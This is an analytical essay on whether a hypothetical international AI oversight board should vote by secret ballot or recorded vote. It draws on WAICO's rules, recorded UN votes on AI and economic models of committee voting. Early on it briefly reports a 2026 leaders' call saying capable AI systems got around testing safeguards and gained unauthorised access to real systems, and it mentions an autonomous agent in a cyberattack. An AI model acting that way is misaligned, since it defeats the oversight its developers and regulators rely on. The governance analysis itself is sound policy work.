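# Secret or Recorded Votes on International AI Oversight Boards

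## What an international AI board would decide, and how a vote can be disclosed

An international AI oversight board, so far hypothetical, would have members from several countries who vote on what developers may do with the most capable AI systems. Whoever drafts its rules has to decide who sits on it, how many votes a decision needs, and who learns how each member voted. In a secret ballot, nobody learns how any other member voted, including the members themselves. In a recorded vote, which parliaments call a roll-call vote, the board publishes each member's choice under the member's or the country's name. The board can also compromise by publishing the count without names (an unattributed vote) or by publishing names, reasons or transcripts after a fixed period (delayed release).

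"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given moment. Leaders wrote in a joint call in September 2026 that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Two days later, the head of the AI company Hugging Face told a UN Security Council meeting about a July cyberattack on his firm that involved an autonomous AI agent, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Governments also worry that AI could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, or escape its developers' control.

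### The decisions

No treaty defines the powers of such a board, so any list of its decisions is partly guesswork. Five kinds seem likely.

The most obvious decision is a ruling on a single model. A developer submits the model and its test results, and the members vote on whether the company may release it, or must withdraw it if it is already on sale. Much of this is a question of fact, such as whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen and whether its safeguards hold, but how much risk to accept is a matter of judgment. One company stands to gain or lose a great deal of money, and its home government will probably have a view.

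Setting a risk threshold is more like legislation. For example, the board might require every developer to add certain protections to models whose hacking ability exceeds a set level. Such a rule also covers models not yet built, which makes it harder for members to know whom they are favouring.

When the board decides whether a company or a state has broken a rule, it acts more like a court, and a member may have to vote on the conduct of their own government. The board might have to issue emergency orders, such as an instruction to cut off access to a model during an attack, within hours and on incomplete or classified evidence. It would also appoint a director, inspectors, and the outside laboratories that run the tests.

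At the Security Council meeting in 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models and check one another's commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast and accurate incident reporting. Both proposals would give a board something to vote on, but in Xinhua's account neither man named a body that would vote.

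### What exists in December 2026

No international organisation yet rules on whether a company may release a particular model. At the regional level, the European Union has a committee of member-state delegates under its AI Act. Several bodies have some of the features an international AI board would need.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the one with a voting rule. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. At least five more (Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). According to the international lawyer Konstantinos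 Magliveras, who has reviewed the agreement article by article, WAICO's functions are all civilian and include matching supply and demand among members, building capacity, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source work. They do not include approving or halting models.

A Council of all members makes WAICO's decisions. Under Article 7, two-thirds of the members must attend, and the Council decides by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting". With 29 members, a quorum is 20 (two-thirds of 29 is 19.3), and if all 20 vote, at least 14 must agree (two-thirds of 20 is 13.3). Magliveras's figure of 13 is slightly too low. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. In an organisation of three, a quorum is two, and both must agree because two-thirds of two is 1.3, so Magliveras is mistaken in warning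 that a single state could decide.

| Member states | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 34 | 23 | 16 | 23 |

The table assumes that nobody abstains. In the UN General Assembly, members who abstain do not count as voting, and if WAICO follows the same rule, abstentions reduce the number of votes needed. If eight of 20 states present abstained, eight votes from the remaining twelve would be enough. In the three-member case, one vote would be enough if the other state present abstained. Magliveras's worry therefore still holds in a weaker form, and it gives outsiders a reason to want abstentions included in any published count.

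In a way, consensus hides more than a secret ballot does. If the chair asks for objections and nobody raises any, there is no vote to disclose, and a state that disliked the decision but kept quiet looks the same as one that wrote the draft. Magliveras describes no rule on whether the fallback vote is secret or recorded, and he presumes that the Council's rules of procedure will fill the gaps in the agreement. If so, WAICO's members may still have to choose between secret and recorded votes.

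The United Nations has two AI bodies, and neither issues rulings. The General Assembly created both by resolution in August 2025 (summarised in United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and assesses evidence. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations in their first report, on the ground that doing so would politicise the panel's work. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of all 193 member states with companies, academics and civil society. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets again in New York in May 2027, when its present mandate ends.

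*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) comes closest to requesting a board. Its signatories asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. By 21 September, leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission had signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by then. Asking states to "explore" an institution does not commit them to creating one, and a power to convene states is much weaker than a power to halt a model.

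France did join a narrower text in November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Oversight stays with "competent national authorities". In the United States, even access to models before release is voluntary. Tanner and colleagues note that the executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of government access to a model and expressly disclaims any licensing.

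### Two recorded votes on AI

States have already held recorded votes on AI governance, but on resolutions and appointments, never on a model. In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in non-military AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which drew on the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ (Kommersant), reports 42 and adds that the draft goes to the full Assembly in December. The figure from the UN release is the better one to use, and with a recorded vote anyone who doubts a total can count the names.

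The record includes states' reasons as well as the vote totals. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft tried to steer a separate UN process before the substantive talks had begun. Canada said its objections, which Australia and New Zealand shared, were mainly procedural. Mexico voted yes but asked for respect for the mandates of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Zambia abstained, citing a lack of secured money for poorer countries to take part in the next dialogue. A bare count would group Zambia with 46 other states that may have abstained for quite different reasons. Russia's deputy envoy told the press that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free of dictation by certain states and corporations, and that its opponents were hiding behind tricks.

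The record cannot show whether any of these governments voted differently because their votes were public, since nobody held the same vote in secret.

In the other recorded vote, in February 2026, the Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, as the United Nations reported. The states voted on the Secretary-General's list as a whole, so the record could not show which members a state had doubts about. Ukraine's stated reason showed that it objected to one of them, a Russian expert, as WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. The speaker for the Group of 77, the UN's bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Many diplomats regard an openly divided vote as a failure, whichever side wins.

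Recorded votes also let delegations point out voting mistakes. The United Nations' published record of Second Committee votes for 2025 lists every state by name under each draft, sometimes with a note. After one vote, the delegations of Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia said they had meant to vote in favour. A delegate who marks the wrong box in a secret ballot can't correct it this way, because nobody can match the correction to a ballot paper.

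### What to publish, to whom and when

A disclosure rule is easier to draft if the drafters decide separately what the board publishes, who receives it, and when. People usually argue about disclosure as if it were a single choice.

A hypothetical board has eleven members and decides by simple majority, so six votes carry a decision when everyone votes. Suppose it votes six to five to halt a new model.

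If the board publishes only the outcome, outsiders learn that the model is halted but not how close the vote was. If it also publishes the count, say six to five, they learn that one changed vote would have reversed the decision. Each of the six is a pivotal member, meaning one whose vote alone changes the outcome, and the company's lawyers will consider whom to persuade next time. Publishing names lets them focus on particular members. Published reasons show whether the majority distrusted the test results or accepted them but thought the remaining risk too high, which the company needs to know if it wants to fix the model and apply again. A transcript would also show who raised which points and who changed position during the meeting.

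A board does not have to follow these levels in order. It can publish full reasons in its own name without the vote count or members' names, which would give the company what it needs and shield the members. It could also publish names without reasons, which would leave Ukraine's abstention unexplained.

Withholding names does not always protect members. If the example board publishes a count of eleven to nil, everyone knows how each member voted. If the count is ten to one, the dissenter knows how the other ten voted, and the public can often guess the dissenter from members' statements elsewhere. A unanimity rule has the same effect on every approval, because a measure passes only if every member supports it. This matters because states may not accept a simple majority. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research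 note from the research organisation Forethought, puts majority voting at about 45% of international organisations in the decades after 1945, unanimity at 35% and weighted voting at 20%. It also finds that the strictest rules apply mostly to money, security and amendments to the founding treaty, and a board with power to halt frontier models would deal with at least the first two.

The second choice is who learns how each member voted. Fellow members may already know because they voted by show of hands. Governments may receive this information in confidence. A court hearing a company's appeal may need the board's reasons and the file but have little use for individual votes, unless the company alleges that a member had a conflict of interest. The widest audience is the public, which includes the company's competitors and investors.

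A board can announce a result of "six to five" after either a secret ballot or an unattributed vote, but the two differ in who knows how each member voted. In an unattributed vote, the chair and the other members may have seen each hand go up, and a member's government can ask any of them. In a secret ballot, nobody else sees how a member votes, so the member can tell the government but cannot prove it. A drafter who writes that "votes shall be confidential" should specify which of the two is meant. Confidential disclosure to governments is also vulnerable to leaks on a board like this one, because eleven governments hold the list and any one of them could release it.

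The third choice is when to publish the votes, which can be immediately, after a delay, or never. If publication is delayed, the rule must also specify when the delay begins. A three-year delay that starts at the vote could end while a member is still hoping for reappointment, whereas one that starts at the end of the member's term would end after that decision.

Technical secrets in AI go out of date quickly. The scientific panel's report, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, estimates that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. That is roughly two or three doublings a year, so much of what was commercially sensitive about a halted model may be outdated after a year. Political sensitivity may last far longer, since a government can still resent a vote against its leading company a decade later. It could make sense to release the technical reasons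 for a vote early and the voters' names late, although details that would help someone build a weapon should perhaps stay secret permanently.

### Closed debates and closed votes

Secrecy of debate is separate from secrecy of votes, and drafters who conflate them can end up with a rule they did not want. In the Second Committee, both are public, since delegations explain themselves aloud and the UN publishes their votes. A board could also debate in private and then publish how each member voted, or hold a public hearing and vote by secret ballot, as a club might elect its officers after an open meeting.

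Closed debate lets members raise doubts, ask basic questions, or concede points to opponents without their remarks becoming public. It also lets them discuss trade secrets and classified tests. A secret vote hides each member's final choice from anyone who might reward or punish it. If the debate is public, a secret ballot gives little cover to a member who has argued that a model is dangerous, though it still leaves that member free to vote the other way.

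Debate can be partly open as well. The forum for which Tanner and colleagues wrote their briefing works under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Its published summary reports that "several" participants thought the Geneva dialogue a qualified success and that "others" found it abstract. Such a summary resembles an unattributed vote. Readers can judge the arguments on their merits but cannot tell how many countries the sceptics came from.

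### Four effects, and how to observe them

A disclosure rule is good or bad depending on how it affects the board. Four effects matter most, and each needs a definition that someone could check against the board's files.

Capture is control of the board's decisions by a party it is meant to regulate, or by one powerful state. It is easy to see where capture could come from because the industry is so concentrated. According to the scientific panel, the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China holds about 15%. Funding could also lead to capture. According to Magliveras, WAICO may accept contributions from corporations and individuals if its Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes.

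An auditor would look for capture in the pattern of votes. Suppose the example board has ruled on forty models, ten of them from one member's home country. That member voted to approve nine of the ten, while the other members approved six on average. On the remaining thirty models, the member's record looks like everyone else's. This doesn't prove capture, since the member may know those companies better, but it is a good reason to ask about the votes. The auditor can make this comparison only if the board records how each member voted. A true secret ballot makes members harder to control, but it also removes the best evidence that someone is controlling them.

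National posturing is voting or speaking to please an audience at home rather than following the evidence. One sign is a stated reason unrelated to the case. In the same batch of Second Committee votes, the United States declined to support a text on sand and dust storms, and its delegation explained that this was because the text referred to meetings in Tehran. Governments are entitled to conduct foreign policy in the General Assembly, but on a board that is supposed to judge test results, such an explanation would be posturing, or close to it. A sounder check is to compare how the same members vote on similar cases in a period when names are published and in one when they are withheld. If members side with their home audience more often when their names appear, posturing is the likely explanation. Publishing evaluation results, as the Paris signatories promise to do, would help because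 outsiders could then compare a member's vote with the evidence.

A member is accountable when a principal, the person or body the member answers to, can find out what the member did, demand an explanation and act on a bad answer. Principals may be governments, appointing authorities or the public, and a rule can inform one while excluding another. If the example board confidentially tells governments how each member voted, the eleven governments can hold their members to account, but voters cannot. The observable signs of accountability are whether the principal received the information, whether anyone asked about it, and whether a member ever lost or kept a seat as a result.

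Decision quality is the hardest of the four to measure. A sensible measure is how often the board reaches the right answer given the evidence it had or could have obtained in time. The board can err by approving a model that then does serious harm or by halting one that would have been safe. People usually notice the first error but mostly miss the second, because nobody sees what a halted model would have done. A board that judged itself only by visible disasters would therefore learn to halt too much. Two practices can partly address this measurement problem. Independent reviewers can judge the same file without knowing the result. Members can also record, before they vote, how likely they think a serious incident is within a year of release, and for the models that are released, somebody can later compare those estimates with what happened.

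## How being watched changes the way members vote

Anyone drafting a disclosure rule has to predict how members will respond to an audience. A board's vote is more reliable than one expert's opinion only if members judge at least partly for themselves, and an audience can give them reasons to copy one another or to please someone outside the board. A calculation for the example board shows how much this can reduce accuracy.

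### What independence is worth

Suppose each of the eleven members judges a case correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that exactly k members are right is C(11,k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, where C(11,k) is the number of ways to pick k members from eleven. The board is right if k is at least six, so we add up these terms:

| Members who are right | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | Six or more |
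|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 13.2% | 22.0% | 25.7% | 20.0% | 9.3% | 2.0% | 92.2% |

A majority is right about 92% of the time. This figure is optimistic because real members would read the same test results and make some of the same mistakes.

If five members always copy the chair, those six votes are a majority, so the board is right only when the chair is, which is 70% of the time, and the other five votes never change the result. Copying by fewer members also lowers accuracy. If three members copy the chair, a correct chair needs at least two of the other seven to be right (99.6% likely), but a mistaken chair is outvoted only if at least six of the seven are right (32.9% likely). Overall accuracy is 0.7 × 99.6% + 0.3 × 32.9%, or about 80%.

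National posturing produces a more lopsided result. Suppose four members always vote against approving a model for domestic reasons. If approval is correct, at least six of the other seven must vote yes, which happens with probability 7 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3 + 0.7⁷ = 0.329, or about 33%. If rejection is correct, the board errs only when at least six of the seven wrongly vote yes. That probability is 7 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7 + 0.3⁷ = 0.004, so the board is right 99.6% of the time. If the two kinds of case are equally common, the board's average accuracy is 66%, below the 70% of one member deciding alone. A review that counted only dangerous approvals would miss this problem, because almost all the board's errors are wrongful rejections.

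Seeing one another's votes does not help members reach the right decision, even if they all want to. *Keep Ballots Secret* (Rhim and Goyal, 2012) compares members who vote simultaneously with members who vote in turn and see the earlier votes. If six yes votes are needed, five early ones suggest that yes is correct, but they also mean that the next yes settles the matter, so the next member should be more careful about adding it. The paper proves that these two effects cancel out exactly, so the team does best when members ignore earlier votes. The proof assumes that members share a goal and have equally good, independent evidence.

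### Members who want to look competent

Board members also have career concerns, meaning they want the people who decide their future to think them competent or unbiased. Prat (2005) showed in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that an expert with such concerns may make worse decisions if whoever they act for sees the decision as well as its result.

Prat's model has a single expert, and its numerical example carries over easily to AI. Suppose half of all AI models are dangerous. Half of all experts are good and the other half are weak, but no expert knows which they are. A good expert always recognises a dangerous model but recognises a safe one only half the time. A weak expert is right half the time about either kind. Experts who report what they see are therefore right 5/8 of the time on average (3/4 if good, 1/2 if weak).

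Suppose the expert's government sees the vote and later learns the truth. If the model was dangerous, an expert who voted "dangerous" is good with probability 2/3, and one who voted "safe" is certainly weak, because good experts never miss a dangerous model. If the model was safe, either vote leaves the probability at 1/2. Voting "dangerous" therefore never hurts an expert's reputation and sometimes helps it, so even an expert whose tests suggest that the model is safe will want to vote "dangerous". Experts then stop voting honestly. Their votes no longer depend on the evidence and are right only half the time, and the government learns nothing about the experts from them.

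If the government sees only whether the expert was right, its estimate of the probability that the expert is good rises to 3/5 after a success and falls to 1/3 after a failure. (Prat prints 2/5 for the second figure, but the error does not affect the argument.) The expert then does best by trying to be right, and accuracy returns to 5/8.

Publishing votes does this harm only when one verdict is much better evidence of talent than the other. In the example, members still vote honestly in public if good experts wrongly condemn no more than a quarter of safe models. AI testing may be close to the harmful case, because finding a hidden ability in a model takes skill, while anyone can run a few tests and find nothing. A member who votes "dangerous" on the record may therefore look more skilled than one who votes "safe".

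In Prat's model, only the fear of being proved wrong keeps experts from conforming. Prat concludes that principals should not see an action before they can see its consequences. This supports publishing votes after a delay long enough to show how a released model behaves. A delay helps little when the board halts a model, because nobody ever sees what that model would have done. Prat also found that a government would learn most from looking at the votes in the same cases where it should have promised not to look. A board that relies on secrecy therefore needs a rule that governments can't waive afterwards.

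Even judging experts by results can backfire when one kind of error does much more harm than the other, as Fox and Van Weelden showed in *Costly transparency*. An expert who wants to be proved right will approve a model with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, because the model is likely to turn out safe, even though the board should probably halt it. Li (2024), in *Transparency and Policymaking with Endogenous Information Provision*, found that judging by results can also weaken the evidence lobbyists provide. When everyone knows what a lobbyist wants, a decision-maker looks competent by refusing it, so the lobbyist must supply better evidence to win. Publishing whether decisions turned out well reduces that pressure on the lobbyist. An AI developer that supplies its own test results is in much the same position.

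When a committee votes in secret, outsiders judge each member by the group's decision. In *Decision making in committees*, Levy (2007) found that members then go along with existing biases, including those built into the voting rule. If a reform needs a supermajority, members vote against it more often in secret than in public. One possible reason is that passing a reform reveals more about how members voted than rejecting it does. If the example board needed eight votes to halt a model, outsiders would know after a halt that at least eight members had voted for it, but after a failed motion they would know only that at least four had not.

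The effect of secrecy on an AI board would then depend on the default. Secret voting would mean fewer approvals if models stay off the market until eight members approve them, and fewer halts if models stay on the market until eight members object. *Decision Making in Committees* also reports that secrecy combined with the right voting rule can lead to better decisions than openness, so drafters should choose the required majority and the disclosure rule together. *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma, 2022) explains that in Levy's model, open voting leads able members to vote against the expected answer too often, in order to stand out from the less able.

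Visser and Swank (2007) studied a different response to career concerns. In Mattozzi and Nakaguma's summary, these concerns lead committees to conceal their disagreements and show a united front. A split vote may make outsiders think less of the whole board, because able people looking at the same case tend to agree. If their errors are unrelated, two members who are each right 95% of the time agree in 90.5% of cases (0.95² + 0.05²), while two who are each right 70% of the time agree in only 58%. A board that publishes names may therefore list all eleven members on the same side after they have argued in private. Swank and Visser (2013) later argued that pressure for openness drives members into private meetings beforehand.

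### Private talk, published votes

Keeping the discussion private and publishing the votes looks like a sensible compromise. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) tests it with a model and an experiment. Each committee has two members, who must both agree to change the status quo. High-ability members know the right answer, while low-ability members have only a hint. Members care only about how able an observer thinks they are.

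In theory, members who talk in private admit how much they know and follow whoever knows more, whether or not an observer later sees their votes. If the discussion is public, nobody admits to knowing little. Low-ability members also stick to their first opinion after hearing a good reason to change it, because changing sides would reveal their low ability.

The experiment took place in Zurich in 2013 with 132 students, who played 20 rounds in groups of two voters and an observer. The voters had to decide whether a jar was blue, the status quo, or red. Each had a one-in-four chance of learning the colour for certain. The others saw one ball, which matched the jar 55% of the time. The voters exchanged first opinions, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The observer then estimated how likely each voter was to be well informed, and a higher estimate earned the voter more money. Committees made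 the wrong decision at these rates:

| What the observer saw | Status quo was right | Change was right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Decision and votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

The compromise of publishing the votes but not the discussion failed. It changed the pattern of errors almost as much as publishing everything did, although the theory predicted the same 25.3% error rate as under secrecy. The clearest evidence comes from pairs in which one voter knew that the jar was red and the other had seen a blue ball. These pairs never erred when only the decision was published, but they erred 22.6% of the time when the votes were published too, and 44.8% when the discussion was also published.

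The overall error rates differ by only a few points, with standard errors of about two to three and a half points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that publicity causes more mistakes in total, but much stronger evidence that it changes which mistakes people make. If the status quo is "not released", publishing votes would mean fewer dangerous approvals and more needless refusals. Some boards should want that, because if a wrong approval is three times as harmful as a wrong refusal, the weighted error rate falls from 27.7% when only the decision is public to 23.2% when the votes are public too.

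Levy found the opposite, that secrecy protects the status quo. But Levy's members don't talk before voting, and an AI board would deliberate. Fehrler and Hughes are therefore the better guide here, though two students who must agree are very different from eleven officials deciding by majority.

### Members who fear blame

Some members will care more about who will be angry with them than about looking clever. *Social Pressure, Transparency, and Voting in Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2019) models members who fear blame from an interested observer, such as a job candidate or a party leader. On an AI board, the observer could be a government with a company at stake, so this model comes closest to describing national posturing.

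In the basic version, a project needs every member's approval, and each member judges and cares about only one aspect of it. Without outside pressure, members reject too many projects, because one member's mild dislike can block a project that is excellent in other respects. An observer who wants the project approved offsets this tendency by making it unpleasant to vote no. Some pressure therefore improves decisions, but too much leads members to approve bad projects. The disclosure rule determines how much of the pressure reaches members.

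Take two members, and let the quality of each aspect fall anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal likelihood. Without pressure each votes yes half the time, whereas the best rate for the committee is two-thirds. Let b be the cost to a member of being blamed for a no vote, on the same scale as quality. At the ideal voting rate, casting a no vote costs:

- b if the board publishes names
- 0.5b if it publishes only the count, because the observer can't tell which member objected
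- 0.4b if it publishes only the outcome, because the observer then blames each member with probability 3/5, and the no vote changes the outcome only in the two-thirds of cases where the other member votes yes.

With these costs in Name-Correa and Yildirim's equations, members vote at the ideal rate when b is about 0.22 if names are published, 0.44 if only the count is published, and 0.56 if only the outcome is published. So publishing names suits weak pressure, publishing only the count suits moderate pressure, and publishing only the outcome suits strong pressure.

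Whether secrecy is better depends on the majority required. Name-Correa and Yildirim found that secrecy is better at any level of blame if the required majority is at or below a certain threshold. If members are as likely to favour a project as to oppose it, the threshold on an eleven-member board is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5, or six votes, which is what the example board requires. At six votes, members who ignore the observer already vote in the best way for the board, so pressure can only worsen the board's decisions, and members feel the least pressure when votes are secret. With roughly a three-quarters majority (eight or nine votes) and mild pressure, a recorded vote would do better.

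When a company's home government and an alarmed public press a member in opposite directions, the pressures offset each other. The member responds only to the difference between them and might vote much as if nobody were watching. When a decision requires six votes out of eleven, secret voting is still the better choice, whichever side presses harder.

These results apply more to delegates who each defend a separate interest than to experts reviewing the same file. The more members care about the project as a whole, the less they need outside pressure to correct them, and the stronger the case for secret votes.

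### Bias, ignorance and abstention

In Mattozzi and Nakaguma's model, members can abstain. Competent members know the right answer, and the rest know nothing about it. Every member wants the board to be right, has a private bias towards one option, and wants to look competent. If the board publishes how each member voted, a member gets full credit for a correct vote. If it publishes only the count, outsiders spread the credit evenly, so a member of an eleven-member board gets one-eleventh as much credit for a correct vote.

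Public voting gives members who know the right answer a stronger reason to vote for it when it conflicts with their leanings. Members who don't know the answer could help most by abstaining and leaving the decision to those who do. But abstaining in public would reveal their ignorance, so they vote anyway and usually follow their leanings.

The example board's 70% accuracy per member fits this model if each member has a 40% chance of knowing the answer and otherwise guesses (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7). If the guessers abstain, the board is wrong only when nobody knows the answer and the coin toss that breaks the tie comes out wrong. This makes the board right 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.5 × 0.6¹¹). If the guessers vote, it is right 92% of the time, as before. If even the members who know the answer vote by their leanings, accuracy falls to 50%.

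Secret voting makes both the best and the worst outcomes more likely, depending on how strong members' biases are. When biases are weak, competent members vote correctly under either system, and secrecy helps by letting less competent members abstain. Nobody abstains under either system when biases are strong, so public voting helps by keeping competent members honest. Mattozzi and Nakaguma suggest public voting for congressional committees and secret voting for technical experts whose biases differ little.

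On a board of this size, even a modest concern for reputation can stop ignorant members from abstaining. By their formula, when names are published, ignorant members with almost no leaning abstain only if they value their reputation at less than about 2% of what they think a correct decision is worth. When names are withheld, the limit is about 22%. If the board publishes only its decision, career concerns encourage abstention, because each member's reputation then depends on the board being right. However, competent members with strong leanings then have even less reason to resist them.

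Mattozzi and Nakaguma tested the model on 216 students in Bologna in late 2021, in committees of three that chose between two colours. In each of 30 paid rounds, a student had an even chance of learning the right colour. Everyone earned 10 points if the group was right. Each student was also assigned a colour and earned a bonus if the group chose it, 1 point for a weak bias and 14 for a strong one. To imitate career concerns, the experimenters gave students 1 point for a personally correct vote under "secret" voting and 9 under "public" voting.

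| | Secret | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak bias** | | |
| Uninformed members who abstained | 50.4% | 21.6% |
| Correct decisions, all rounds | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Correct decisions, last five rounds | 88.9% | 76.9% |
| **Strong bias** | | |
| Informed members who voted correctly against their bias | 40.8% | 79.3% |
| Correct decisions, all rounds | 66.5% | 77.8% |
| Correct decisions, last five rounds | 64.8% | 83.3% |

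Individual behaviour changed as the model predicts. Under weak bias, secret voting had a clear advantage only in the last five rounds, and its advantage over all rounds was too small to distinguish from chance. Under strong bias, public voting did better throughout. Because the experimenters set the reward for a correct vote, the results show how people respond to such a reward but not whether publishing names would create one. A delegate's government might reward loyalty instead, which would be like giving the 9 points for the wrong vote.

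An earlier version of the experiment gave members no reward for a correct vote under secrecy. In that version, 21.9% of informed members with a strong conflicting bias voted correctly, compared with 40.8% when a correct vote earned one point. The two versions differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that even a small reward may help members vote correctly when names stay secret.

### Naming the votes but not the conflicts

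A board could also publish how each member voted but withhold some of the information that would explain the vote. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) studies panels that always publish experts' reports under their names and vary only what they publish about conflicts of interest.

An auditor keeps a confidential register of which verdict each expert's interests favor. Before the experts report, the auditor commits to one of three policies: publishing nothing from the register, publishing each expert's conflict by name, or publishing only the number of experts with interests on each side. The experts then file sealed verdicts that they cannot change, and the auditor publishes only after that. When the truth is eventually known, outsiders revise their opinion of each expert's ability, which the experts themselves do not know. An expert who reports against his or her interest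 suffers a private loss, so an expert whose evidence conflicts with that interest weighs the loss against the expected gain in reputation.

Lukyanov and Salakhov calculated this gain for the case where almost nobody follows evidence that goes against their interest. In a large panel, the gain under undisclosed conflicts is four times the gain under named conflicts, and the gain under a published count is five times as large.

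Experts gain least from following the evidence when their conflicts are named, because of the "excuse effect". If outsiders know that an expert has ties to a developer, they learn little about the expert's ability from a vote in the developer's favour, since a biased expert of any ability would have cast it. The expert therefore loses little by being wrong. When outsiders know nothing about conflicts, they can't excuse the vote this way, and the gain is four times as large.

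Outsiders who know how many experts have a given conflict of interest, but not which ones, judge each vote partly by the others. Suppose they know that seven of eleven experts have an interest in approval. If one expert's vote breaks the expected pattern, outsiders revise their guesses about who has which conflict, and so read everyone else's votes differently. In a large panel, this added effect raises the reward for following the evidence from four to five.

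With 11 experts, publishing the vote count gives only a slightly stronger incentive than publishing nothing. Publishing the count multiplies the undisclosed-conflict gain by 5/4 − 5/(2N) + (N + 5)/(N × 2ᴺ⁺¹), where N is the number of experts. For N = 11 this is 1.023, so the ratio is about 1:4:4.1. With nine or fewer experts, publishing the count gives a weaker incentive than publishing nothing, and with three the ratio is 1:4:2.3. The differences between the rules also shrink as behaviour improves, and if every expert already follows the evidence, all three rules give the same incentive.

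Lukyanov and Salakhov also prove that, under some conditions, the count can get some conflicted experts to report honestly when the other two rules can't get any to. The example board would have trouble meeting those conditions, because with eleven members the theorem applies only if each expert's evidence is right less than about 57.5% of the time. If the evidence is right 70% of the time, the board needs more than 40 members for the theorem to apply.

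Publishing the count of members with an interest on each side has a second advantage, which holds for any size of panel. Outsiders who know the named votes and the count can infer as much about the right answer as if they knew every conflict by name, provided members vote the same way in both cases. Suppose seven of the eleven members have an interest in approval and four in refusal, and the vote is six to five to approve. That is one approval fewer than interests alone would produce. If evidence is right 70% of the time and conflicted members follow it less than about two-thirds of the time, this narrow approval is mild evidence against the model.

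Publishing the vote count may also help when a board halts a model. If the truth never comes out, the reputational gain from following the evidence almost disappears under the other two rules, at least when few experts follow it. With a published count and eleven experts, the gain is still about 57% of what it would be with undisclosed conflicts and a known truth, because each expert's vote can be checked against the others'.

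All of this fails if outsiders can already guess the conflicts of interest. Lukyanov and Salakhov acknowledge that an auditor cannot create anonymity by withholding a list that affiliations already reveal. On an international AI board, nationality will often reveal the conflicts. When the board rules on an American company, everyone will guess where the American member's interests lie, and perhaps those of a member whose country has a rival company. Publishing a count then hides nothing, and the board is back at the 1 in the ratio. Because outsiders expect the American member to support the company, they will hardly take that support as a sign of incompetence if the model proves dangerous.

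A count could still be useful for conflicts of interest that a member's nationality doesn't reveal, such as consultancy fees, shares or research grants. Also, the experts in the model advise without discussing the case first, whereas members of an AI board would deliberate and then decide. Lukyanov and Salakhov know of no institution that follows the model's exact procedure.

### Which members suit which rule

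In these models, "secret" mostly means that outsiders do not see how each member voted. Mattozzi and Nakaguma, like Name-Correa and Yildirim, also assume that members cannot prove how they voted, since otherwise everyone who had voted the popular way would prove it. Their arguments for secrecy therefore apply more safely to a true secret ballot than to an unattributed vote by show of hands.

| Members' traits and setting | Rule favoured | Source |
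|---|---|---|
| Competent, with strong biases | Recorded vote | Mattozzi and Nakaguma, model and experiment |
| Weak biases, and some members don't know the answer | Secret ballot with abstention allowed | Mattozzi and Nakaguma, model and, less clearly, experiment |
| Keen to look able, when one verdict looks cleverer | Delayed release, once results are known | Prat, model |
| Afraid of blame, deciding by simple majority | Secret ballot, publishing only the outcome | Name-Correa and Yildirim, model |
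| Slightly afraid of blame, with a large majority required | Recorded vote | Name-Correa and Yildirim, model |
| Conflicts that outsiders can't guess, on a board of ten or more | Recorded vote with a count of conflicts | Lukyanov and Salakhov, model |
| Conflicts obvious from nationality | No gain from publishing only a count of conflicts | Lukyanov and Salakhov, model |

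## Boards of independent experts: evidence from central banks

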